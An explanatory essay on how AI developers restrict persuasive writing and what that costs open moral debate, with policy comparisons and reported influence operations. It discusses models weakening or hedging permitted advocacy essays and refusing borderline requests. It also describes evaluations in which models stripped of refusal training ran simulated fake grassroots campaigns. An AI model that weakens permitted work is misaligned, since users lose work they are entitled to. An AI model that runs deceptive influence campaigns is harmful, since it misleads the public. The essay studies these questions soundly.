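# Restrictions on Persuasive AI Writing and the Needs of Open Moral Debate

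## What are persuasive-content restrictions, and where do they meet moral debate?

Persuasive-content restrictions are rules, trained refusals, filters or account penalties that limit text written to change what people believe or do. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adopt these restrictions because people can use cheap, fluent persuasive text to spread disinformation, recruit for violence and manipulate the public on a large scale. But people who have to settle a contested moral question, in a legislature or on a hospital ethics committee, have good reason to want the best case for each side, and a language model can write it in seconds.

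Suppose four people ask the same model for persuasive writing. The first wants an essay arguing that the law should permit euthanasia. The second wants that essay rewritten for a specific neighbour, whom he names and whose husband died in the spring. The third wants a thousand versions to post from accounts with invented names. The fourth wants a pamphlet that recruits for a violent group.

| Request | Position | Method | Audience | Scale | Concealment |
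|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Legalise euthanasia | Argument and evidence | Anyone | One text | None |
| Essay for the neighbour | The same | Argument fitted to her grief | One named person | One text | She may not know that the writer built it around her |
| Thousand posts | The same | Argument, plus a false show of numbers | The public | A thousand texts | Who is writing, and how many they are |
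| Pamphlet | Join a violent group | A call to act | Possible recruits | One text | None needed |

The first three requests share a position, so a developer who restricted that position would block the harmless essay along with the fake campaign. Judging requests only by their method of argument would not work either, since each of the thousand posts might be honest and well reasoned when read alone. A developer would have reason to refuse the pamphlet because of the act it asks for, even if it carried a true signature, went out in a single copy and described the group's grievances accurately.

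The neighbour is the hard case, because anyone who writes to a bereaved friend considers her grief, and most people would call that tact. The objection to the second request has to be that it is manipulative, because the writer means to use her grief to get past her judgement.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or actions by communication, whether fair or unfair. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide it by what happens to the other person's reasoning. They define rational persuasion as openly pursuing a goal with facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so that it succeeds only if the case survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.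 They treat deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. By that definition, the thousand posts deceive even if every sentence in them is true, because they leave readers with a false belief about who is speaking and how many people agree.

Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. That description fits hidden targeting well but fits nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure badly. These tactics are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, yet people commonly call them manipulative. The entry sorts the main theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion.

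Each family gives a different reading of the letter to the neighbour. Suppose the letter dwells on her husband's last weeks. If manipulation is any influence that works by something other than reasons, the letter is manipulative, but so is much ordinary moral argument. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and few people would want to outlaw that. One could widen "reason" to include appropriate feeling, but then someone has to say which appeals to feeling are appropriate, and that is more or less the question the theory was meant to answer.

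On the trickery account, the letter is manipulative if it induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or guilt out of proportion to anything the neighbour did. Theorists disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. Some ask whether the persuader regards the reason offered as bad, others whether it is in fact bad. The difference matters a good deal for software because, if the persuader's own view decides, manipulation can't always be detected from the text. A sincere campaigner and a cynic could send the neighbour identical letters, and only the cynic would be manipulating her. On the pressure account, the letter is manipulative if, say, the writer lets her know that their friendship depends on her answer.

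One-sidedness raises a similar difficulty. An advocate selects which facts to present, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that even accurate information might manipulate people when it is selected this way. It also suggests that exaggerating one option's merits probably works best on someone who mistakes the speaker for an objective adviser. A reader who knows that an essay argues one side, and who also has the other side's essay, is in a much better position than one who takes it for neutral advice.

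Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), reviews the existing theories and suspects that no definition will capture it. Anne Barnhill proposes asking instead which specific feature of an influence prompts the complaint, and whether influence of that sort is a problem. Developers already do something like this when they ban fake accounts or hidden sponsorship by name, so they don't have to decide what manipulation is.

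Another dispute is whether attempted manipulation matters apart from its results. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt as a harm in itself and measure it separately from the effect. In nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, they found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A filter that counted such cues would therefore measure influence poorly, though it might still catch conduct worth stopping regardless of its effect.

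### The four layers, and what is visible from each

A developer can restrict persuasion at four layers: a usage policy, the model's trained behaviour, automated classifiers, and account investigations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* has a similar list that adds model testing. OpenAI likewise treats trained behaviour as one safeguard among several. The layers differ in the evidence available to them, and many disputes about persuasive writing arise from that difference.

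A usage policy is a contract about what customers may do. It can cover conduct that the text itself doesn't reveal, such as how a customer uses an essay after the chat. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bars customers from inventing personas to mislead others about how many people hold a view, whatever the view is. Such a policy deters some customers. It also gives the company grounds to warn, limit or expel others, but only once someone has noticed what they are doing.

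The second layer is the model's conduct. Developers publish behaviour specifications, which describe how a model should respond, and train the model to follow them, so it answers some requests in full and declines others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant has only the current interaction to go on and rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. A memory feature can carry some facts about one user between chats, but no information about what other accounts are doing. If the third requester asks for his thousand essays one at a time, from many accounts, each request may look exactly like the first requester's.

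Classifiers are separate programs that score text for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), they analyse what the user typed and evaluate the reply, before or after delivery. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time has no more context than the model, but a company can adjust it without retraining the model. Classifiers also make mistakes, and Anthropic tells its customers that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

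Campaigns become visible only at the fourth layer. Anthropic uses one tool, Clio, to summarise and cluster conversations across many users, and another to summarise individual users' interactions and flag worrying ones for human review. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence*, its investigators also use public sources and tips from intelligence partners. They identify who is behind the activity where they can, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity, including influence campaigns, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company banned the accounts in each case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

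One drawback of investigation is that it requires a company to examine its customers' conversations. Another is that it usually happens after the model has written the texts, so the model has to comply or refuse on the least evidence, before investigators can tell a debating society from a troll farm. A cautious developer will be tempted to compensate by having the model refuse more.

### Why the same argument serves both

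A group deliberating about euthanasia would want an essay with accurate facts, concrete cases, answers to the obvious objections, and a starting point that doubtful readers can accept. A propagandist trying to decide the question for them would want the same essay, because the same qualities make an argument useful for both purposes.

The evidence suggests that AI writing persuades more through information than through psychological tricks, which a developer could train out while leaving the arguments in. Among the experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the factual richness of a model's answers affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did, and Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents moved voters in three countries by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on targeting is mixed. Matz and colleagues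 (2024) found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Even so, a developer who wants a model's essays to be much less persuasive will probably have to make them less informative too.

A model can hold back an argument in two ways. In a refusal, it declines to produce what the user asked for. Weakened compliance is subtler, because the model does produce the argument, but in a shorter, vaguer or more heavily qualified form than it could. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The reply OpenAI approves sets out the plan, while the one it marks as a violation starts by treating the venture as something the user must first justify ethically. A model might treat the euthanasia essay the same way, spending half of it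 on warnings and never making the strongest point.

Weakened compliance may well damage moral debate more than refusal does. People who are refused know that an argument is missing and can look for it elsewhere, but those given a weak essay can't easily tell whether the model could have argued the position better or the position itself is weak. A committee that asks for both sides and gets one strong argument and one weak one could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the second side has a weak case.

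Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants affects the outcome of a moral debate. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran two debates on the same medical dilemma, each among six AI personas with different moral outlooks. The only change in the second debate was that a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist. The four personas in both debates changed their final positions. However, two simulated debates are a small sample, and language models may change position more easily than people do.

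### The long reflection

Losing one side of an argument does the most harm when nobody can reverse the decision. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill introduced the idea of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it values before making irreversible choices. Stefan Torges, in a 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, quotes him as imagining perhaps ten billion people "debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years". Toby Ord, in a passage from his book *The Precipice* that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, places the period after humanity has secured its long-term survival. Critics reply, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*, that reaching such security would itself require large and irreversible decisions, for instance about global governance. More recent versions are shorter. Forethought's *Bootstrapping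 to Viatopia* describes a one-month pause that decision-makers could extend step by step with the help of advanced AI advice.

MacAskill expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI advisers, and he told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies currently decide how much and what kind of discretion those advisers have. One possible check is to have two advisers argue against each other, an idea that comes from research on supervising AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements while a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is meant to point out what the judge would have missed in the other's case. In OpenAI's illustration, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday, a second recommends Bali, and the first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. *AI Debate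 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares how human judges assessed disputed factual claims with help from either two opposed debaters or a single AI consultant.

A judge can eventually check the answers to questions about passports and other factual matters, but may not be able to check whether euthanasia is permissible. Torges also argues that changing what one values takes experience and practice that no adviser can supply. On moral questions, then, the better reason to have opposed advisers is that each raises points the other would omit. That reason no longer applies if a developer has trained one of them to hold back.

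## What persuasive writing do AI developers allow and refuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their models write a one-sided essay on a contested moral question such as euthanasia. Both refuse to help anyone recruit for a violent group or stir up hatred of people for their religion, race or similar traits. They differ most over honest political messages that are tailored to particular readers or mass-produced. OpenAI forbids many of these, while Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting in November 2026 and now focuses on deception.

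### How OpenAI treats political persuasion

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and neither the developers who build on OpenAI's models nor their users can switch them off. Developers or users can change the defaults, which rank lower. In the version of 27 October 2025, the main rule on political persuasion is a root rule, so a debating society that built its own practice tool could not turn it off.

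The rule forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Political writing for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or cause it supports. For example, the model should write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election if a user asks for one. It should decline to write a letter that plays on the insecurities of a user's neighbour John to turn him against the mayor, and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at John. It should also decline to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain by dwelling on their economic anxieties.

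OpenAI's rule against manipulation also covers targeted persuasion that needn't manipulate anyone. For example, it forbids a request for a letter persuading Black men aged 32 to back abortion bans, though the request doesn't call for lies, pressure or an appeal to fear. A minister might want much the same letter, with sincere arguments, for the younger men of his congregation. OpenAI describes the restriction as caution while its models become more persuasive, and says it is looking for ways to let them engage with more political content.

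OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announces a revised version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, with some sections added and others retired. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged the new document as a whole philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. OpenAI had already said it hoped to relax the persuasion rule, however, so the 2025 wording of that rule is a less reliable guide to current practice than the wording of most other rules.

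In another of the 2025 examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters, who is especially interested in AI policy, is thinking of voting for Candidate X. He wants to test his beliefs and asks the model to change his view. OpenAI counts two replies as violations: a flat refusal, and a reply telling him that X would be terrible for AI policy. In the approved reply, the model declines to tailor its persuasion to him. It then offers information on AI policy and on matters that might concern a parent, followed by the general case that supporters of Candidate Y make.

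OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The loophole is real, but closing it also denies honest users a good way to test a belief, which is to hear objections that address their own reasons for holding it. This man asked for those objections. The distinction is also slight, since a model that selects facts for a father interested in AI has already tailored its answer to some extent.

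It is also unclear how much moral argument the rule covers. The abortion example suggests that a moral question counts as political once someone proposes a law about it. A letter urging a particular neighbour to give up meat proposes no law, and a model could reasonably treat it as covered by the rule or not.

### Arguing for Stalin but not for camps

OpenAI also strongly commits to open discussion alongside these limits. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced an earlier version that February, promises freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". In the October text, OpenAI tells the model not to steer people towards an agenda of its own, including by refusing to engage with controversial topics. It also warns against avoiding topics in a way that, at scale, "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". The model should generally be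 willing to argue from any point on an opinion spectrum, and OpenAI's examples include a case for Stalin.

Root rules on extremism and hatred exclude some positions from that spectrum. If a user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS, the model should refuse and outline how such pamphlets work and how families and teachers can counter them. OpenAI also marks it as a violation if the model disowns the views of ISIS and then writes the pamphlet anyway. If a user asks for all the reasons Christians should be put into camps, the model should refuse and offer to discuss religion's role in public life or the history of religious persecution.

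The grounds for these refusals differ. The pamphlet would recruit readers for an organisation that kills people. The request about Christians specifies no audience and no action beyond making a list, so the reason for refusing it has to be the position itself. Little is lost by refusing that list, but a rule of this kind also affects people with better purposes. A history student might want the best case that defenders of the United States' internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War could have made, to understand why so many people accepted it. OpenAI allows hateful material in analytical or educational settings if the reply doesn't endorse or legitimise it. The student could therefore get an account of what officials argued, but probably not an essay arguing it at full strength.

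The boundary is harder to place for a defence of Stalin. One that stuck to industrial growth and the victory over Germany would break no rule. A defence of the purges looks much like praise for an extremist agenda that promotes violence, which OpenAI forbids. But critics would raise the purges first, so the best case for Stalin has to address them. OpenAI also instructs the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. When it is unclear which side of the boundary a request falls on, the model has more reason to hold back than to argue.

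The same problem arises in the current dispute over "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. OpenAI approves a paragraph that condemns the practice as harmful and outdated, and would treat a refusal to write it as a violation of its rules. Suppose participants in a medical ethics seminar then asked for a reply from the viewpoint of a religious counsellor who offers the therapy. The right response would depend on whether a defence of the practice demeans a protected group and whether it misstates the medical evidence. Careful readers of the rules could disagree about how much of the reply the model should write.

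When the model answers in its own voice, OpenAI asks it to divide its attention among views roughly according to their level of support. This works well for factual questions, where it keeps the model from giving equal space to the claim that the earth is flat, but less well for moral questions. A moral view's popularity is weak evidence that it is right, and a model that followed the instruction in 1750 would probably have given little space to the case for abolishing slavery. A user can ask for the minority case directly, and the model should then argue it, but the user has to know already that the view exists and is worth asking about.

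### When the user supplies the text

OpenAI makes one exception that applies to all of these categories. The model may translate, summarise, paraphrase, classify or reformat text that a user has pasted in, or correct its grammar, even if the model is not allowed to write that text itself. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has a pamphlet gains little from a translation, which many other tools could produce, while content moderators and researchers need such help every day.

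Under the exception, the model may work only with material in the user's text and may not add new disallowed content or fill in missing parts. The user must paste the text itself, not just a title or a link. A moderator could therefore have the model translate an Arabic recruitment pamphlet into English, but not fix a weak paragraph in it.

In moral debate, the exception therefore helps with arguments that somebody has already written down. If the only available defence of an unpopular position is clumsy, the model can summarise it, but a faithful summary will be clumsy too. OpenAI also rules out any "good cause" exception, so a researcher's legitimate purpose doesn't entitle her to new disallowed material.

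OpenAI's rules are oddly more permissive about extremist writing than about targeted political manipulation. OpenAI classes extremist and hateful material as "sensitive" content, which the model may reproduce in educational settings. One approved reply quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s and explains why the language dehumanises people. But OpenAI classes targeted political manipulation as "restricted" content, for which the only exception is transformation. If these rules are taken literally, a teacher preparing a class on propaganda could get a labelled example of extremist writing, but not a made-up example of a letter designed to manipulate an anxious voter.

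### Campaign messages in bulk

OpenAI restricts bulk political campaigning through its usage policy, which customers agree to by contract. The policy has mattered more since 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page on the policy, defines political campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restriction applies to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

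OpenAI allows campaign staff to use its models for internal memos, research summaries, budgets, data analysis and event planning. They may also use the models to brainstorm slogans and to draft or edit speeches, scripts and talking points for a person to deliver. Staff may not use the models to create or automatically distribute campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts or comments at scale, to decide which voter should get which message, or to build a chatbot that talks to the public on the campaign's behalf. OpenAI also prohibits fake endorsements and fake letters from voters. It prohibits producing individualised messages for distribution even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

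OpenAI justifies the limits by saying they give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This argument for delay doesn't depend on showing that campaign messages produced at scale are deceptive or harm their readers, and it should weaken as people get used to AI-written political messages. OpenAI gives no date or test for deciding when that has happened.

The limits don't depend on deception, so they prohibit some honest conduct. For example, a hospice charity that opposes a ballot measure on assisted dying might want to email 40,000 supporters, with one version for nurses, another for clergy and a third for families, all truthful and signed. OpenAI prohibits this, but it allows the charity's director to give a speech that the model drafted, even if ten million people watch it on television. OpenAI's limits depend on the number of messages and how the charity distributes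 them, so the size of the audience hardly matters.

Whether a message counts as campaigning under OpenAI's definition also depends on timing. If assisted dying isn't on any ballot, a drive to change the public's mind about it promotes no candidate, party or measure, so it isn't campaigning, though separate rules on lobbying and impersonation may still apply. Once the question qualifies for the ballot, the same emails become prohibited campaign messages. Voters most need to hear both sides then, but that is also when mass automated messaging could do the most damage.

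### Anthropic's route from positions to deception

Anthropic started from a far broader ban. Its usage policy that took effect on 6 June 2024 told customers not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also barred them from lobbying officials, even truthfully. Read literally, the policy ruled out essays for or against legalising euthanasia. The quoted rule appeared under a heading about political campaigns and elections, so Anthropic may have had only organised campaigning in mind. But *Updating our usage policy*, which introduced the change, described the ban just as broadly. A hospital ethics committee that wanted an essay on each side could not easily have told whether it was breaking the rule.

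Anthropic dropped its broad ban the following year. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company had adopted the ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content might affect democratic processes, but users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, and allowed lobbying that did not rely on fabricated information. It still considered the risks to democracy serious, so it seems to have decided that the ban stopped too much ordinary writing.

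Anthropic lists 12 November 2026 as the effective date of its current usage policy. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's rules already covered such conduct in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A single section now covers all deceptive campaigns, political or commercial.

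In that section Anthropic forbids inventing people and organisations to mislead readers about where a message comes from. It also forbids hiding who paid for content meant to influence public opinion or officials, and presenting outlets under common control as independent. The section includes a newer kind of deception, which is planting sites that seem to corroborate one another where search engines and AI systems look for answers. This could matter to moral debate, since a committee that asks an AI system for the main arguments on euthanasia might get one group's talking points presented as the views of several independent sources. The section also covers people who build or sell the tools for such campaigns.

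Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's new rules with the previous version and found that they no longer prohibit "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". He also notes that Anthropic no longer lists automatically published media content as a high-risk use, a classification that had required human review and disclosure of AI involvement. However, the company may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one. An honest campaigner therefore has more freedom under the rules but may face action on weaker evidence, although the possible penalties now include a warning.

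Some limits still depend on what a text argues. Anthropic forbids promoting violent extremism, hateful behaviour, or "discriminatory practices" based on protected attributes such as religion, sex or disability. People disagree about which practices are discriminatory. Opponents of affirmative action call it racial discrimination, while its supporters regard it as a remedy for discrimination. There is a similar dispute about churches that ordain only men. Anthropic could block one side of either debate if it applied the term "discriminatory" broadly, but would block very little that people seriously debate if it limited the term to uncontroversial cases.

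The four requests that opened the comparison of position, method and scale fare quite differently under these texts.

| Request | OpenAI, October 2025 Spec and campaigning rules | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One essay for legalising euthanasia | Allowed | Forbidden if read literally | Allowed |
| The same case, fitted to a grieving neighbour | Refused, with an untargeted letter offered instead | Forbidden if read literally | No general ban on targeting |
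| A thousand posts from invented people | Forbidden, most clearly if there is a ballot measure | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Recruitment pamphlet for a violent group | Refused | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The companies now differ most clearly on the letter to the neighbour. Anthropic bars products and services that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. But that wording fits an app built to pressure grieving people better than one letter from a friend, so the decision about the letter is left largely to the model.

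### What Anthropic asks of Claude itself

While a usage policy binds customers, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model itself should behave. It says Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who do hold them would recognise and endorse. Debaters can check whether an essay for euthanasia meets this standard by showing it to people who campaign for euthanasia and asking whether it makes the case they would make. A model could follow OpenAI's instruction about proportion and still fail this test if it gave a minority view its fair share of space but argued for it badly.

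Under the constitution, Claude can also argue a side at a user's request without breaking Anthropic's strict honesty standards. Those standards apply to sincere assertions, meaning statements that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. When people ask for Claude's own opinion on a divisive question such as abortion, Claude should by default keep it to itself, much as a civil servant might. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly and avoid false balance.

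Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced answers when people ask questions without requesting advocacy. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets the aim of comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses on political topics. A voter who asks about abortion policy should therefore get an even-handed survey, while a debater who asks for the case against abortion should get an advocate's brief. Claude can meet both aims as long as it can tell which kind of request it has received. The brief is weaker if Claude treats it like a survey and adds a paragraph of objections that nobody asked for.

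Claude's constitution relies mostly on Claude's judgement and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. This lets Claude take account of a grieving neighbour, whom a rule about demographic groups wouldn't cover. But outsiders find judgement harder to predict than rules, and a user who gets a hedged essay can't cite a clause when complaining.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's and Meta's rules are closer to Anthropic's present approach than to OpenAI's. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 forbade misleading claims about democratic processes intended to deceive, and allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Meta's policy for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, prohibited disinformation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human writing. But anyone could download Llama and run it on their own computer, where Meta could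 not see what they wrote, so the policy depended heavily on users' goodwill. In January 2025, xAI adopted a more general acceptable-use policy for its Grok models, asking people to obey the law, do no harm and respect the guardrails.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke developers' published guidelines into more than 100 separate statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had AI models judge whether the replies complied. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent across 16 models from six developers.

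The test was lenient in one respect. It mainly checked whether a developer's models followed that developer's guidelines, and the judges were the developer's own models, which might well share the same blind spots. The statements also covered every kind of behaviour, so a model could do well overall and still write weak essays for unpopular positions. Weak essays are hard to identify anyway, because the judge needs some idea of how good the argument could have been.

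A slightly later audit suggests that part of the fault lies in the specifications. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated several hundred thousand requests that forced a choice between two values a developer might want a model to respect. Twelve leading models gave sharply different responses in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec and found that all five broke it on the same request 5 to 13 times as often when the request had produced sharp disagreement. They traced many of these problems to contradictory or ambiguous instructions. A defence of Stalin's purges would be a good test case, since OpenAI asks its models to argue any side but also to praise no violent agenda. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both audits, so the percentages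 may not hold for today's models.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some figures on customers' compliance, drawn from 250,000 conversations in a single week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75 percent of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app, and elections or voting in about 0.51 percent. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002 percent. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. The figure suggests that ordinary users rarely ask for forbidden election content, but it is a poor guide to organised campaigns, whose requests can look innocent individually.

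## What misuse are the restrictions meant to prevent?

Developers restrict persuasive writing mainly because they fear disinformation, which misleads the public about the facts or about who is speaking, and radicalisation, in which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause. OpenAI and Anthropic described more than a dozen AI-assisted influence operations in 2026, most of which reached few people. The evidence on radicalisation is much thinner, and some of the attackers who consulted chatbots wanted technical help rather than arguments.

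Disinformation campaigns and recruitment pamphlets call for different restrictions. A developer can object to a disinformation campaign's lies or fake names without restricting its argument. The objection to a recruitment pamphlet is to what it urges, so a restriction has to cover the argument itself.

### False facts and false authors

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake-news operation run by one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh. The operator supported the Awami League, a party out of power since the 2024 uprising, and wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that used Claude to produce fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator, who wrote in private that "no one knows the news is fake", meant the output for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy.

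Another case involved mostly sound facts posted under false identities. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans on X and commented that data centres were raising household electricity bills, with links to legitimate news stories. Many real Americans say the same thing, and OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it depends on data centres. That is a good reason for its rule to depend on the false identities and not on the opinion.

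### Three operations and how far they reached

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its material.

A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran the largest publishing network in Anthropic's September report. It used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real journalism with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite ways for different audiences. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical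 articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response from real readers, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two.

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station that broadcast the material daily on FM. The operator, whom Anthropic linked to Politology, an influence branch of the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points for Claude to work from. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president, drew up criteria for scoring staff articles, and recommended which employees to keep. Local news outlets and Telegram channels spread the content further, so Anthropic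 rated the operation Category Four.

The third operation got its articles into established newspapers by inventing an academic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes it to a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote commentary on African politics that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that he exists, and traced his photograph to a St Petersburg law student's profile. The operation's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four because editors had published the articles.

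### Was the writing the bottleneck?

The operations that produced the most text did not reach the most people, which suggests that a shortage of persuasive text was not holding these operations back.

| Operation | What the model wrote | Channel | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Its own sites and fake accounts | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
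| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on X | One |
| "Manuel Godsin" | Long commentary articles | African news sites | Low Four |
| Bangui radio | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio, local outlets, Telegram | Four |

Better evidence comes from an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of the operation's users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference in views.

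This is close to an experiment, because all six tweets had the same model, prompt and political aim behind them. But six tweets is a small sample, their wording differed, and whoever ran the larger accounts may have picked the better ones. View counts also don't measure whether readers changed their minds, which takes an experiment on attitudes to detect.

Other operators used little AI writing. The International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community promoted by ChatGPT users in Russia, filled its website largely with other people's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a check of 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts, 34 of which came from elsewhere on the internet. The users had ChatGPT write the social media posts that advertised the articles.

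AI writing still made a difference in these campaigns. In one, on behalf of an alleged Russian cult leader, Russian speakers used ChatGPT to produce comments in Argentine Spanish, which they might otherwise have had to pay someone to write. The Bangladeshi operator did alone what would once have taken a small newsroom. The Godsin articles had to be good enough for an editor to accept, so competent prose helped the operator reach an audience that somebody else had built. Early bans may also partly explain why several operations reached few people. Anthropic points out that it sees campaigns while their operators are still producing material, and that it stopped some before they had time to find readers.

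Some of the help most useful to manipulators was technical work rather than persuasive writing. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with census data and voter records for all 222 parliamentary constituencies and software for running about a thousand fake accounts. The software made new accounts look established before they started campaigning. An AI developer that refused every political essay would still need to restrict coding help to stop a customer from building such a platform.

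### Can a model run the whole campaign?

The worry about scale grows if a model can distribute messages as well as write them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported its first tests of whether models could plan and run an influence operation without a person prompting each step. The tests used simulated social media platforms with moderators and opponents who pushed back. There were two scenarios, each with 70 success criteria. In one, the model had to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate by faking a grassroots campaign. In the other, it had to find divisions between social groups and inflame them with emotional messages.

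To measure what the models could do, the testers removed most of the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview then met 59.5 percent of the criteria for the first scenario and 42.1 percent for the second. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, met 54.4 and 33.7 percent. With its normal training, Mythos Preview scored near zero because it generally refused from the start.

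Anthropic judged that even the unrestricted model needed substantial human direction. It was weakest at managing fake personas and networks, coordinating delivery and deceiving people on a large scale, which are mostly problems of distribution. This fits the evidence from real operations, where writing was easier than the rest of the work.

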